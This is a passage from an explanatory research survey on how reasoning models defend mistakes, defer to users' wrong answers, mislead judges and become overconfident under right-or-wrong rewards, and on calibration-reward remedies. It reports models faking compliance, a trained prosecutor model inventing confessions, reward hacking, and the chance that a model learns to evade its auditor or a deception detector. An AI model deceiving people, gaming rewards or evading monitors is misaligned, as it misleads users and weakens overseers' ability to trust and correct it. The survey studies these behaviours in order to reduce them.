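The three models usually kept their mistakes, even allowing for the missing successes. They made 375 attempts at these puzzles and solved 82. If all 82 successes had started from a wrong belief, the models would have given up their mistakes in 104 of 375 attempts, or 28%. The true rate is therefore between 7.5% and 28%.

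Ding and colleagues ran four other models at every available level of reasoning effort, and more reasoning helped three of them. From the lowest level to the highest, Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose from 29.6% to 74.4%, GPT-6 Sol's from 28.8% to 52.8% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate stayed roughly the same. The researchers' analysis of failed reasoning covered three other models, so its findings may not apply to the models that benefit most from thinking longer.

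Across models, those that reasoned more did worse. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3, which has no medium setting and ran at high, used about 24,000. Ding and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate 55,000 correct solutions with its reasoning switched off. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above Kimi K3's. Although Qwen3.5-9B had practised on other versions of the same puzzles, which Kimi K3 presumably hadn't, this suggests that learning to read the screen helped more than thousands of tokens of reasoning about a misreading.

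### From pictures to text

Mistakes on a visual puzzle are hard to correct because the model checks its answer by looking at the same picture with the same flawed perception. With a contract or a calculation, it can compare its claim with exact words or numbers, so rechecking is more likely to find the error. The rates from *TuringSpace* therefore shouldn't carry over directly to text.

Still, the general pattern seems to appear there. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most failures begin early in the reasoning. The model then writes many more steps, each plausible on its own and consistent with the original error. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that speculative ideas were more common in failed reasoning than in successful reasoning, and came later. In one failed attempt, the model settles on a wrong number after citing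 "the time I've spent and the references I recall", which resembles the appeal to remembered CAPTCHAs.

Wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with length and then falls. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning causes the errors, since models may write more about problems they find hard. Cases in which a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it are better evidence that reasoning can do harm. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes earlier research in which explicit reconsideration came before the change of approach in more than 67% of such cases. It also cites work in which models spent much of their reasoning confirming earlier conclusions and rarely caught an error by doing so.

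Expressions of doubt are a poor sign that a model has checked anything. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models correct themselves and acknowledge uncertainty more than ordinary models do, but that other behaviours are more closely associated with right answers.

Models can correct their own wrong answers when they follow a structured procedure. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested one that returns to the model's first answer if confidence in the corrected one is low. Models with 14 to 120 billion parameters improved consistently, but for models with 3 to 8 billion, the original answer was often better than any correction.

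Models also sometimes recover without such help. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested vision models by giving them a misleading start to their reasoning. One model first accepted that a boat was far from some potted plants, then noticed an inconsistency and correctly decided that they were next to each other. Other recoveries relied on general knowledge instead of the picture, such as the fact that kites usually fly high. Qwen3.8-Max relied on the same kind of assumption when it decided that toys are never stacked. Such assumptions can correct a mistake in a typical case but reinforce it in an unusual one.

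### When the mistake comes from the user

A user can also supply the wrong belief. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked five reasoning models about pictures, including clock faces, pathology images and mathematical diagrams. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time with a wrong answer from the user. The user might state the answer, say they believed it, express great confidence in it, claim authority or say that other people agreed.

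The plain statement was the most effective. When it came in the same message as the question, models adopted the wrong answer 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% when the user claimed authority and 39.8% when the user said others agreed. The rate varied widely between models. Averaged over all five kinds of pressure, it was 17% for Gemini 3 Flash and 60% for Mistral Small 4.

When models gave in to a user's wrong answer, their chain of thought usually argued for it. They seldom reasoned to the right answer and then gave the user's. To test whether the reasoning produced the wrong answer or merely accompanied it, Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written when nobody disagreed, left the user's claim in place and had the model write only the final answer.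 This restored the right answer in 79.2% of the mathematics cases but only 31.4% of the pathology cases.

Some of the recovery may be copying, since restored reasoning that ends with the right answer could lead a model to repeat it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a test in which a small model saw its own correct steps followed by a wrong answer line, and gave the wrong answer 69% of the time. But copying can't easily explain why the restored reasoning helped so much less with pathology.

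A better explanation may be that the models often didn't know the pathology answers. The questions were yes-or-no, and the five models got only 53–66% of them right before any pressure. If the models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, more than half of those right answers were luck. A model that is guessing has good reason to defer to a user who might know better. This makes it less alarming that Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning gave way to the user's objection in 95.7% of the pathology cases when the objection came after the model had answered.

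Islam and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and how often it gave in.

There is no evidence that developers rewarded any of the models in these studies for persuasion, so the behaviour alone doesn't show a learned preference for misleading arguments. A model can argue for a mistake simply because each new step has to fit the earlier text. Many chat models receive some training on human approval, which could encourage them to agree with users, but neither *TuringSpace* nor *Talked Out of the Truth* compares the same model before and after such training.

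### What a plausible explanation does to a judge

A justification can still affect a judge that reads it, whatever its origin. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They changed only the explanation given for the answer.

GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 main questions and got 96 wrong. One kind of explanation was the reasoning it produced with its answer, another was a justification it wrote afterwards, and a third used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows averages for the 14 judges.

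| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Justification written afterwards | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Reasoning produced with the answer | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

Deliberate persuasion worked no better than ordinary explanation. Among the 41 techniques, those that sounded more persuasive weren't more effective. A model can therefore mislead these judges just as well by explaining the reasoning behind an honest mistake as by using a misleading strategy.

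The explanations raised both *a* and *b*. With the model's original reasoning, the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 19.1 points to 16.9. A reward from these judges would therefore encourage a model to explain both right and wrong answers, but not to favour false explanations over true ones. The larger problem is that the judges accepted most wrong answers even without an explanation. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the rise in *b*.

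Cai and colleagues used two controls to check whether any text would have had the same effect. Generic text with no details made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and reasoning borrowed from a different question made them much less willing. Even among wrong answers a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted 36–39% when they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with generic text.

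Being able to answer a question only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations of wrong answers. On 70 easier questions, the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own, but persuasive explanations still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. On the main questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations did sway Luna on a separate set of questions.

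Telling judges to answer the question themselves first increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, and telling them to be conservative increased it by 25%, though the effects varied a lot between models. Zhou's similar remedy almost eliminated the acceptance of wrong answers in grade-school mathematics, but Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems. The judges here could answer only 52% of the main questions, so their own attempts were much less useful for checking other answers.

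### Human readers

Evidence about people is less well controlled. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 students who had taken a course in digital circuits to compare answers from versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. On the first seven of ten questions, no model's answer matched the official solution, but students still rated an incorrect response as correct in 68% of their judgments.

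The first question showed a circuit whose output runs through the sequence 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and then repeats. GPT and Claude treated it as a standard counter and explained how it would count from 0 to 7. As with the stacked toys, they replaced an unusual case with a familiar one. All three models correctly answered two later questions that followed a familiar textbook design.

The 68% figure probably overstates how easily explanations fool students. The students knew which model had written each answer and had chosen which two to compare, so a model's reputation may have influenced them. The marking was also strict. On two of the seven questions, the models designed circuits that did the required job but broke a rule about how to build them, and students who accepted these weren't entirely wrong. Nobody judged the answers without their explanations, so there is no equivalent of the comparison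 that Cai and colleagues made with models.

Readers could use a chain of thought to find where an answer went wrong if they could tell which steps the answer depends on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 80 people. The researchers took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Readers then had to choose, from four sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions.

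This is a harsh test of understanding. In one example, about a runner's sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, because without it the model wrote something else. A reader who chose the sentence that gives the 60 metres would have scored nothing, despite finding the source of the fact. The result shows that people can't predict how a model's text will change, which is a problem for anyone who treats that text as a record of how the model works. They may still be able to follow and criticise the argument. The study also didn't test whether readers can spot a wrong answer, because it used easy problems that both models had solved.

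### Whether reasoning or false reasoning makes models dishonest

A model that defends its mistakes isn't necessarily more likely to lie. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested models on harmful requests, such as asking for instructions to make a weapon. The models could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving an answer that looked dangerous but wouldn't work. Four Qwen3 models pretended to comply 5.5% of the time with reasoning on and 3.6% with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

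Reasoning raised the rate from 5.1% to 19.4% in the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, but lowered it in the three smaller ones, a difference the average hides. Four models are too few to show whether size is the reason. Even the models with reasoning "off" did some, because the prompt told them to weigh the options in writing before choosing, which makes the comparison less clean. A fake recipe for a weapon protects people, so willingness to write one may be a poor guide to willingness to mislead an ordinary user. Across nine models, the tendency to fake did not correlate significantly with a standard measure of lying.

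In an experiment described on an online forum in 2026, two researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to read blog posts and argue for the most compelling conclusion about each author's gender. It was wrong 29% of the time. The researchers trained one copy of the model on its wrong answers and another on its right ones, then tested both on unrelated tasks, including questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The two copies changed in almost the same way, which suggests that the changes came from the additional training rather than from the answers being wrong.

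The researchers then looked for cases closer to lying by selecting 34 persuasive wrong answers and applying a classifier to the model's internal activity from before the model began to reason. The classifier identified the author's true gender 74% of the time, so the model often had some information favoring the correct answer. Training on these answers made the model slightly more likely to adopt the Chinese Communist Party's framing of censored subjects, but had no effect on a test of lying under pressure.

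This seems to conflict with the Old Bailey experiment, where fabrication spread to two other tasks. But all three of those tasks involve persuading someone with a short list of facts, whereas guessing a blogger's gender has little in common with discussing censorship. The prosecutors also earned a reward whenever a fabrication changed the juror's mind. In most of the blog experiments, the model only imitated finished answers, so no listener's reaction affected what it learned.

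## Why training on correct answers can produce overconfident wrong ones

A model can become overconfident even when it isn't trained to persuade anyone. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores only the final answer, so the model gets no extra reward for admitting doubt. "The answer is 12, but I'm only 20% sure" and "The answer is certainly 12" receive the same reward.

Training also rewards guessing more than admitting ignorance. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess gets an average reward of 0.2, while "I don't know" gets 0. Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, producing one lucky guess, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". GRPO gives the lucky guess an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts −0.38. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as the wrong answers, and reinforces the lucky guess along with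 its tone. Mehul Damani, a doctoral student at MIT, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that standard training gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know".

This reward doesn't pay for misleading anyone. But a reader who trusts the model's tone can still come away with a false belief.

### Measuring overconfidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence:

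ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a version of the measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table calculates both measures for 100 imaginary answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Adds to ECE | Adds to overconfidence-only version |
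|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 | 0 |
| All answers | 100 | 68 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The overconfidence-only version can't exceed ECE, because it leaves out some of the same terms.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. As Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. In the example, the model could do this by saying "68%" every time, but the reader wouldn't know which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

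"Confidence" can also mean either the number a model writes when asked how sure it is or the probability it assigns to its own output, calculated from the token probabilities. The second measures how likely the model is to write the text, not how likely the text is to be true. A model that always gives the same wrong date assigns that answer a probability close to 1, while a model that phrases the right date in ten different ways may assign each phrasing a low probability.

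Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with a right-or-wrong reward and compared its stated confidence with the probability it gave to its answer tokens. Both were badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error of about 0.37, but the token probability was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.72, against 0.50 for stated confidence). They explain that the model usually settles on an answer in its chain of thought, so it is almost certain to repeat that answer at the end. Reasoning that defends an early mistake would have the same effect.

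### Confidence rises everywhere, accuracy mostly at home

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, with thinking mode switched off. The average probability the model gave its own outputs rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence alone rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The reported averages are presumably adjusted for length, because the paper's formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an output, and a thousand tokens at 0.99 each would give 0.00004.

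The rise in overconfidence is less certain than the rise in confidence. Ma and colleagues attribute the two overconfidence figures to AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, but the figures match the averages across all five of their mathematics tests. Averaged across those tests, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248. An overconfidence-only error of 0.362 can't be part of a total error of 0.248, so Ma and colleagues must have calculated the two differently or made a mistake.

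The model's stated confidence also became better calibrated by the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE). ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372 because accuracy rose by 11 points, more than stated confidence did. But the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so it became almost useless for spotting the model's mistakes.

Other experiments help explain these mixed results. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of models' stated confidence before and after training on right-or-wrong rewards, including results from *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

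| Experiment | ECE on tasks like those in training | ECE on other tasks | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5, factual questions | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 53% → 54% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5, mathematics | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 48% → 53% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3, mathematics | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 | 45% → 44% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5, mathematics | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 44% → 48% |
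| Lee and Lee, Qwen3, mathematics | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 | 51% → 47% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama, mathematics | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 46% → 40% |

In every row, ECE fell on familiar tasks and rose on unfamiliar ones. Training seems to make the models more confident on all tasks but reliably more accurate only on the kind they practised. So the common claim that right-or-wrong rewards damage calibration holds mainly for questions unlike those in training, which will include many of the questions users ask.

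In the first row, the scores after training are what a model would get if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. The trained model got 37% of the factual questions wrong, and its ECE was 0.37. On the other tasks, it got 46% wrong, and its ECE was 0.46. Its AUROC was 0.50 in both cases.

### What the proofs establish

Ma and colleagues offer two proofs to explain overconfidence. The first covers a single question and a perfectly flexible model, with no term in the objective that encourages variety. They conclude that the best policy puts all its probability on one correct output, but in their appendix they prove only that any mixture of correct outputs earns the same maximum reward. A model that alternates between two correct solutions scores as well as one that always gives the first, so the reward allows a model to settle on one output but doesn't require it.

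If a model always answers correctly, its certainty is justified. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence arises when this certainty spreads to similar questions where the answer is wrong. They don't prove that it spreads this way, but the idea fits the results on unfamiliar tasks.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe this narrowing as a common effect of right-or-wrong rewards. To address it, they train a model to give several answers, each with its own confidence. For a feverish, underweight patient who was coughing up blood, one of their models suggested tuberculosis (0.4), pneumonia (0.3) and bronchitis (0.3). But in their medical test, the first diagnosis listed was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give only one.

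In their second proof, Ma and colleagues conclude that, for an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. They assume that the model's average confidence on a question exceeds its accuracy, and that its correct outputs tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Under these assumptions, making correct outputs more common raises the average confidence, which is already too high.

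The proof also treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, although training can change accuracy. Suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.90, which is 0.40 above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 0.6, average confidence rises to 0.91. Measured against the old accuracy, the gap grows to 0.41, but against the new accuracy it shrinks to 0.31. The proof therefore identifies a conflict for methods that pull confidence towards a fixed target, but it doesn't show that more accurate models must be worse calibrated.

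### Rewarding calibration

The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on stated confidence. Damani and colleagues do this in Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 1, it earns 1 or −1, for an average of 0.20. Overclaiming now costs something.

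Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. A calibrated model with a probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p*², which rises with accuracy. Guessing is still rewarded, since a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average, but the average reward is highest when the model states that 20% chance.

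Replacing the Brier term with another rule for grading forecasts can make a wrong answer score higher than the model's best answer. If the new term were the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, a calibrated model with a 60% chance of being right would score about −0.07 on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR by training Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they removed so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward. On other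 tasks, RLCR's ECE was still large at 0.21, though much better than the 0.46 with the right-or-wrong reward. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

RLCR had little effect on accuracy in that experiment, but other researchers found larger losses. In Lee and Lee's mathematics tests, models trained with RLCR were less accurate than those trained with the right-or-wrong reward, by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024, though that test has only 30 problems.

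The reward formula may explain this. A right answer earns 2*q* more than a wrong one with the same stated confidence, *q*. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, so a model that states low confidence on hard problems has less to gain from solving them. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group should reduce this difference somewhat.

Ma and colleagues address this problem by training the answer and the confidence separately. Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness and penalizes the confidence tokens for missing a target. The target is halfway between the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the average result of its group. If six of eight attempts are right, for example, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones. Both rewards still change the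 same network, so some interference remains possible.

DCPO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, which Ma and colleagues compare with the untrained model's 0.435. But RLCR reached 0.139 in the same tests, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was higher accuracy.

Two later studies, by Wang and colleagues and by Fan, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026), tested the same methods on Qwen3-8B with versions of the same training problems. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE on mathematics.

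| Tested by | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |

DCPO was about four points more accurate than RLCR in two studies and slightly less accurate in the third. It was slightly better calibrated in two studies and clearly worse in Fan and colleagues' study, which averaged three training runs. The studies used different test problems and training settings, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

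Even within a row, the prompt can affect accuracy. The first row's 57.4% is the ordinary model's score when asked to state its confidence, which it hadn't been trained to do. It scored 60.4% without that request. RLCR therefore lowered accuracy by either 0.9 or 3.9 points, depending on which figure is the baseline.

DCPO's penalty may also contribute to its uneven calibration because it uses the absolute distance from the target, which favours the median target over the average. In the example with six right attempts out of eight, a model that can't tell which attempts are right has an average penalty of 0.19 if it states the true probability, 0.75, but only 0.125 if it states 0.875. The proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a scoring rule that rewards stating the true probability, which absolute distance does not.

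### Doubts about the stated number

Several methods from late 2026 build on the observation that models state their confidence using only a few different numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. A model that never gives a confidence of 30% can't learn from its rewards when to give it. After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

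Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning that trains the model to imitate its own answers, with corrected confidence figures spread evenly across the scale. The model imitates the reasoning only when the answer is right. The added stage reduced RLCR's expected calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks, without lowering accuracy.

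Fan and colleagues reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and compare the probabilities the model gives them instead of asking it for a number. This produces a continuous value that training can adjust directly. In mathematics, the more confident half of the model's answers were 98.6% correct, compared with 95.8% for DCPO and 92.7% for the right-or-wrong reward. Part of this difference comes from the model's better overall accuracy.

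Fan and colleagues also found that models trained on right-or-wrong rewards contain more information about their mistakes than their stated confidence shows. When they averaged over all the confidence figures such a model might have written, instead of using the one it wrote, its AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.86 with no further training, while ECE hardly changed. So when a model writes "0.95" beside a wrong answer, it may have been more likely to write a lower number than when it writes "0.95" beside a right one. This means ignorance doesn't fully explain the overconfidence, though it isn't evidence of an intention to deceive.

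Lee and Lee keep the model's stated confidence and also ask how confident it is in its reasoning. For right answers, they penalise any difference between the two figures, and for wrong answers they penalise confidence in the reasoning. With the Llama model, this recovered more than half of the accuracy that RLCR had lost and reduced ECE from 0.29 to 0.25.

Rewarding expressions of uncertainty can create new problems. If "I don't know" earned a fixed reward of 0.3, a model would earn more by giving up on every question it had less than a 30% chance of answering correctly, including those it might have learned to solve. *UCPO* (2026) finds that existing rewards for uncertainty can lead to reward hacking or overconfidence. It proposes calculating advantages separately for certain and uncertain responses, and adjusting the reward for uncertainty as the model improves.

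### Calibrating the judge instead

All these methods need an answer key during training. Without one, developers could try to calibrate the judge. If the reward is the judge's probability that an answer is right, and those probabilities stay calibrated on the policy's own answers, the average reward equals the policy's accuracy, so the policy can't raise it by making wrong answers more convincing. Such a judge resembles the rational listener in the prosecutor example, whose beliefs a persuader can't shift on average.

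In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested such a judge at the company FuturixAI. The judge, based on a 27-billion-parameter model, gives a probability that the final answer is correct without seeing the answer key. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then left the judge unchanged while training Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
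|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.9% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

On the policy's own answers, the judge's expected calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge based on the same model. Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign of reward hacking, but training lasted only 100 steps, and the judge was much larger than the policy, unlike the weak judges discussed earlier.

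The judge was less reliable on problems the policy usually failed. It gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy has the most to gain from convincing wrong answers on hard problems like these. The judge's calibration could also fail later in training if the policy found a kind of mistake that the judge overrates.

### What calibration can't prevent

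A well-calibrated model can still overstate its confidence when its reward depends on someone else's belief. A model selling a damp house might correctly estimate a 30% chance that the cellar is dry, give that figure when an auditor asks, and tell the buyer that the cellar is dry. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an AI shop assistant, whose claims changed much more with training than its estimated beliefs did.

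If the buyer trusts percentages, the seller can also use its stated confidence to persuade. Suppose the seller's reward is the rise in the buyer's belief minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. Claiming to be 95% sure when 30% would be accurate increases the average penalty by (0.95 − 0.30)², or about 0.42. If the exaggeration raises the buyer's belief by more than that, it still increases the seller's reward. A larger weight on the Brier score would make exaggeration less rewarding, as could the penalties on misleading tactics that some researchers have tried.

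Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score applies only to the claim it is attached to. RLCR checks the confidence in the final answer but not the argument for it, so a model could invent a quotation and still give a well-calibrated 60% confidence in its conclusion. A true statement can also mislead. A seller who mentions the fresh paint in the cellar can rightly be 100% sure of that statement while the buyer is misled into thinking the cellar is dry.

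## Changing the reward, the examples and the horizon

A seller with well-calibrated beliefs can still mislead a buyer if doing so is rewarded. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning, the reward for a conversation, when that reward is decided, or how far back in the conversation it applies. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly with small models and simulated listeners.

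### Instructions and examples

For the mildest safeguard in the Old Bailey experiment, Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. In two stronger versions, the prosecutor also imitated clean examples before reinforcement learning began. To produce these examples, either the prosecutor itself or GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, prosecuted 200 of the training trials repeatedly. The researchers kept 614 conversations in which the automatic auditor found no misaligned strategy.

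| Safeguard, before reinforcement learning | Fall in misaligned strategies, Qwen3-4B | Fall in misaligned strategies, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | 6% | 14% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean examples | 19% | 27% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | 45% | 16% |

Each version then trained for 100 steps on the remaining 921 trials, with the change in the juror's belief as the reward. The misaligned strategies soon returned, although models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer than models that hadn't.

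Good examples change a model's starting point, but the reward still favours the same strategies. In the earlier example with two styles of argument, the misleading style began at 10% and ended at 69%. Halving its starting share to 5% would lower its final share only to 51%.

### A penalty for misaligned strategies

Wei and colleagues therefore changed the reward as well. After each conversation, the auditor decided which of the 11 misaligned strategies the prosecutor had used, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 for each one:

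reward = rise in belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of different misaligned strategies

After 200 steps with this reward and the guidance prompt, misaligned strategies had fallen by 57% for Qwen3-4B and 55% for Qwen3-8B. In models that had first imitated GPT-5.4-mini, they fell by 72% and 60%. Having the models imitate their own clean examples made little difference by the end. The baseline for these percentages is presumably the model before reinforcement learning, though Wei and colleagues don't state it.

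The penalised models were less persuasive than those trained on belief alone. Their average effect on the juror rose by 27% and 26%, or by 31% and 49% after GPT-5.4-mini's examples, compared with about 76% and 132% without any safeguards. Not all of this difference is a real loss, though, because the unpenalised prosecutors made the juror surer of guilt than honest evidence should.

Some lies also increase the reward despite the penalty. Suppose the real evidence would move the stubborn juror from 0.1 to 0.45. The table excludes the format score.

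| What the prosecutor adds to the real evidence | Final belief | Rise in belief | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| An invented confession | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| An invented confession and five more inventions | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| An invented confession and an order to convict | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The invented confession raises the reward despite the penalty because it adds more than 0.3 to the juror's belief. It can add that much only if the juror's belief would otherwise have ended below 0.7. The penalty is therefore weakest as a deterrent in trials with little real evidence, where the defendant is more likely to be innocent.

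The five extra inventions add nothing to the penalty because the auditor's label for fabrication is yes or no, so the prosecutor loses 0.3 whether it invents one item or six. The auditor already lists every fabricated claim, so the researchers could have penalized each one. At 0.3 per claim, the prosecutor with six inventions would receive −0.95, but the one that invented only the confession would still receive 0.45. A penalty above 0.9 would make any detected fabrication a net loss with this juror, though it would also punish the prosecutor much more for the auditor's false alarms.

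Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe. Distortive strategies, which include fabrication and misrepresentation, were harder to reduce. One possible reason, which Wei and colleagues didn't test, is that an invented confession may often add more than 0.3 to the juror's belief, while an order to convict may not. Coercion may also be easier to avoid, because a model can drop a sentence like "I urge you to update your belief" without changing its case, but it can't easily avoid a fabrication it doesn't recognise as one.

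GRPO's scoring within groups may also explain why clean examples made the penalty work better. The penalty can't discourage fabrication in a trial where every conversation contains some, and clean examples should make conversations with no fabrication more common. This too is an inference from how GRPO works.

The penalty also reduced misaligned strategies outside the courtroom, when the models sold houses or gave nutrition advice, and again coercion fell more than distortion. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror instead, combining guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty still gave the best balance between persuasion and alignment. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-14B.

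A more serious doubt is that the same model, the auditor, both decided the penalties and measured the improvement, so a prosecutor could have improved its score by learning to fabricate in ways the auditor misses. If the auditor caught only half of a certain kind of distortion, the average penalty for it would be 0.15, and a smaller gain in belief would make it worthwhile. Human checkers mostly agreed with the auditor, and some of the conversations they checked came from penalised models halfway through training. This makes widespread evasion less likely, but the sample was small. Training a model against a detector that reads its internal activity for signs of deception carries the same risk, since the model could learn either to be honest or to evade the detector.

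### Recognising fabrications without avoiding them

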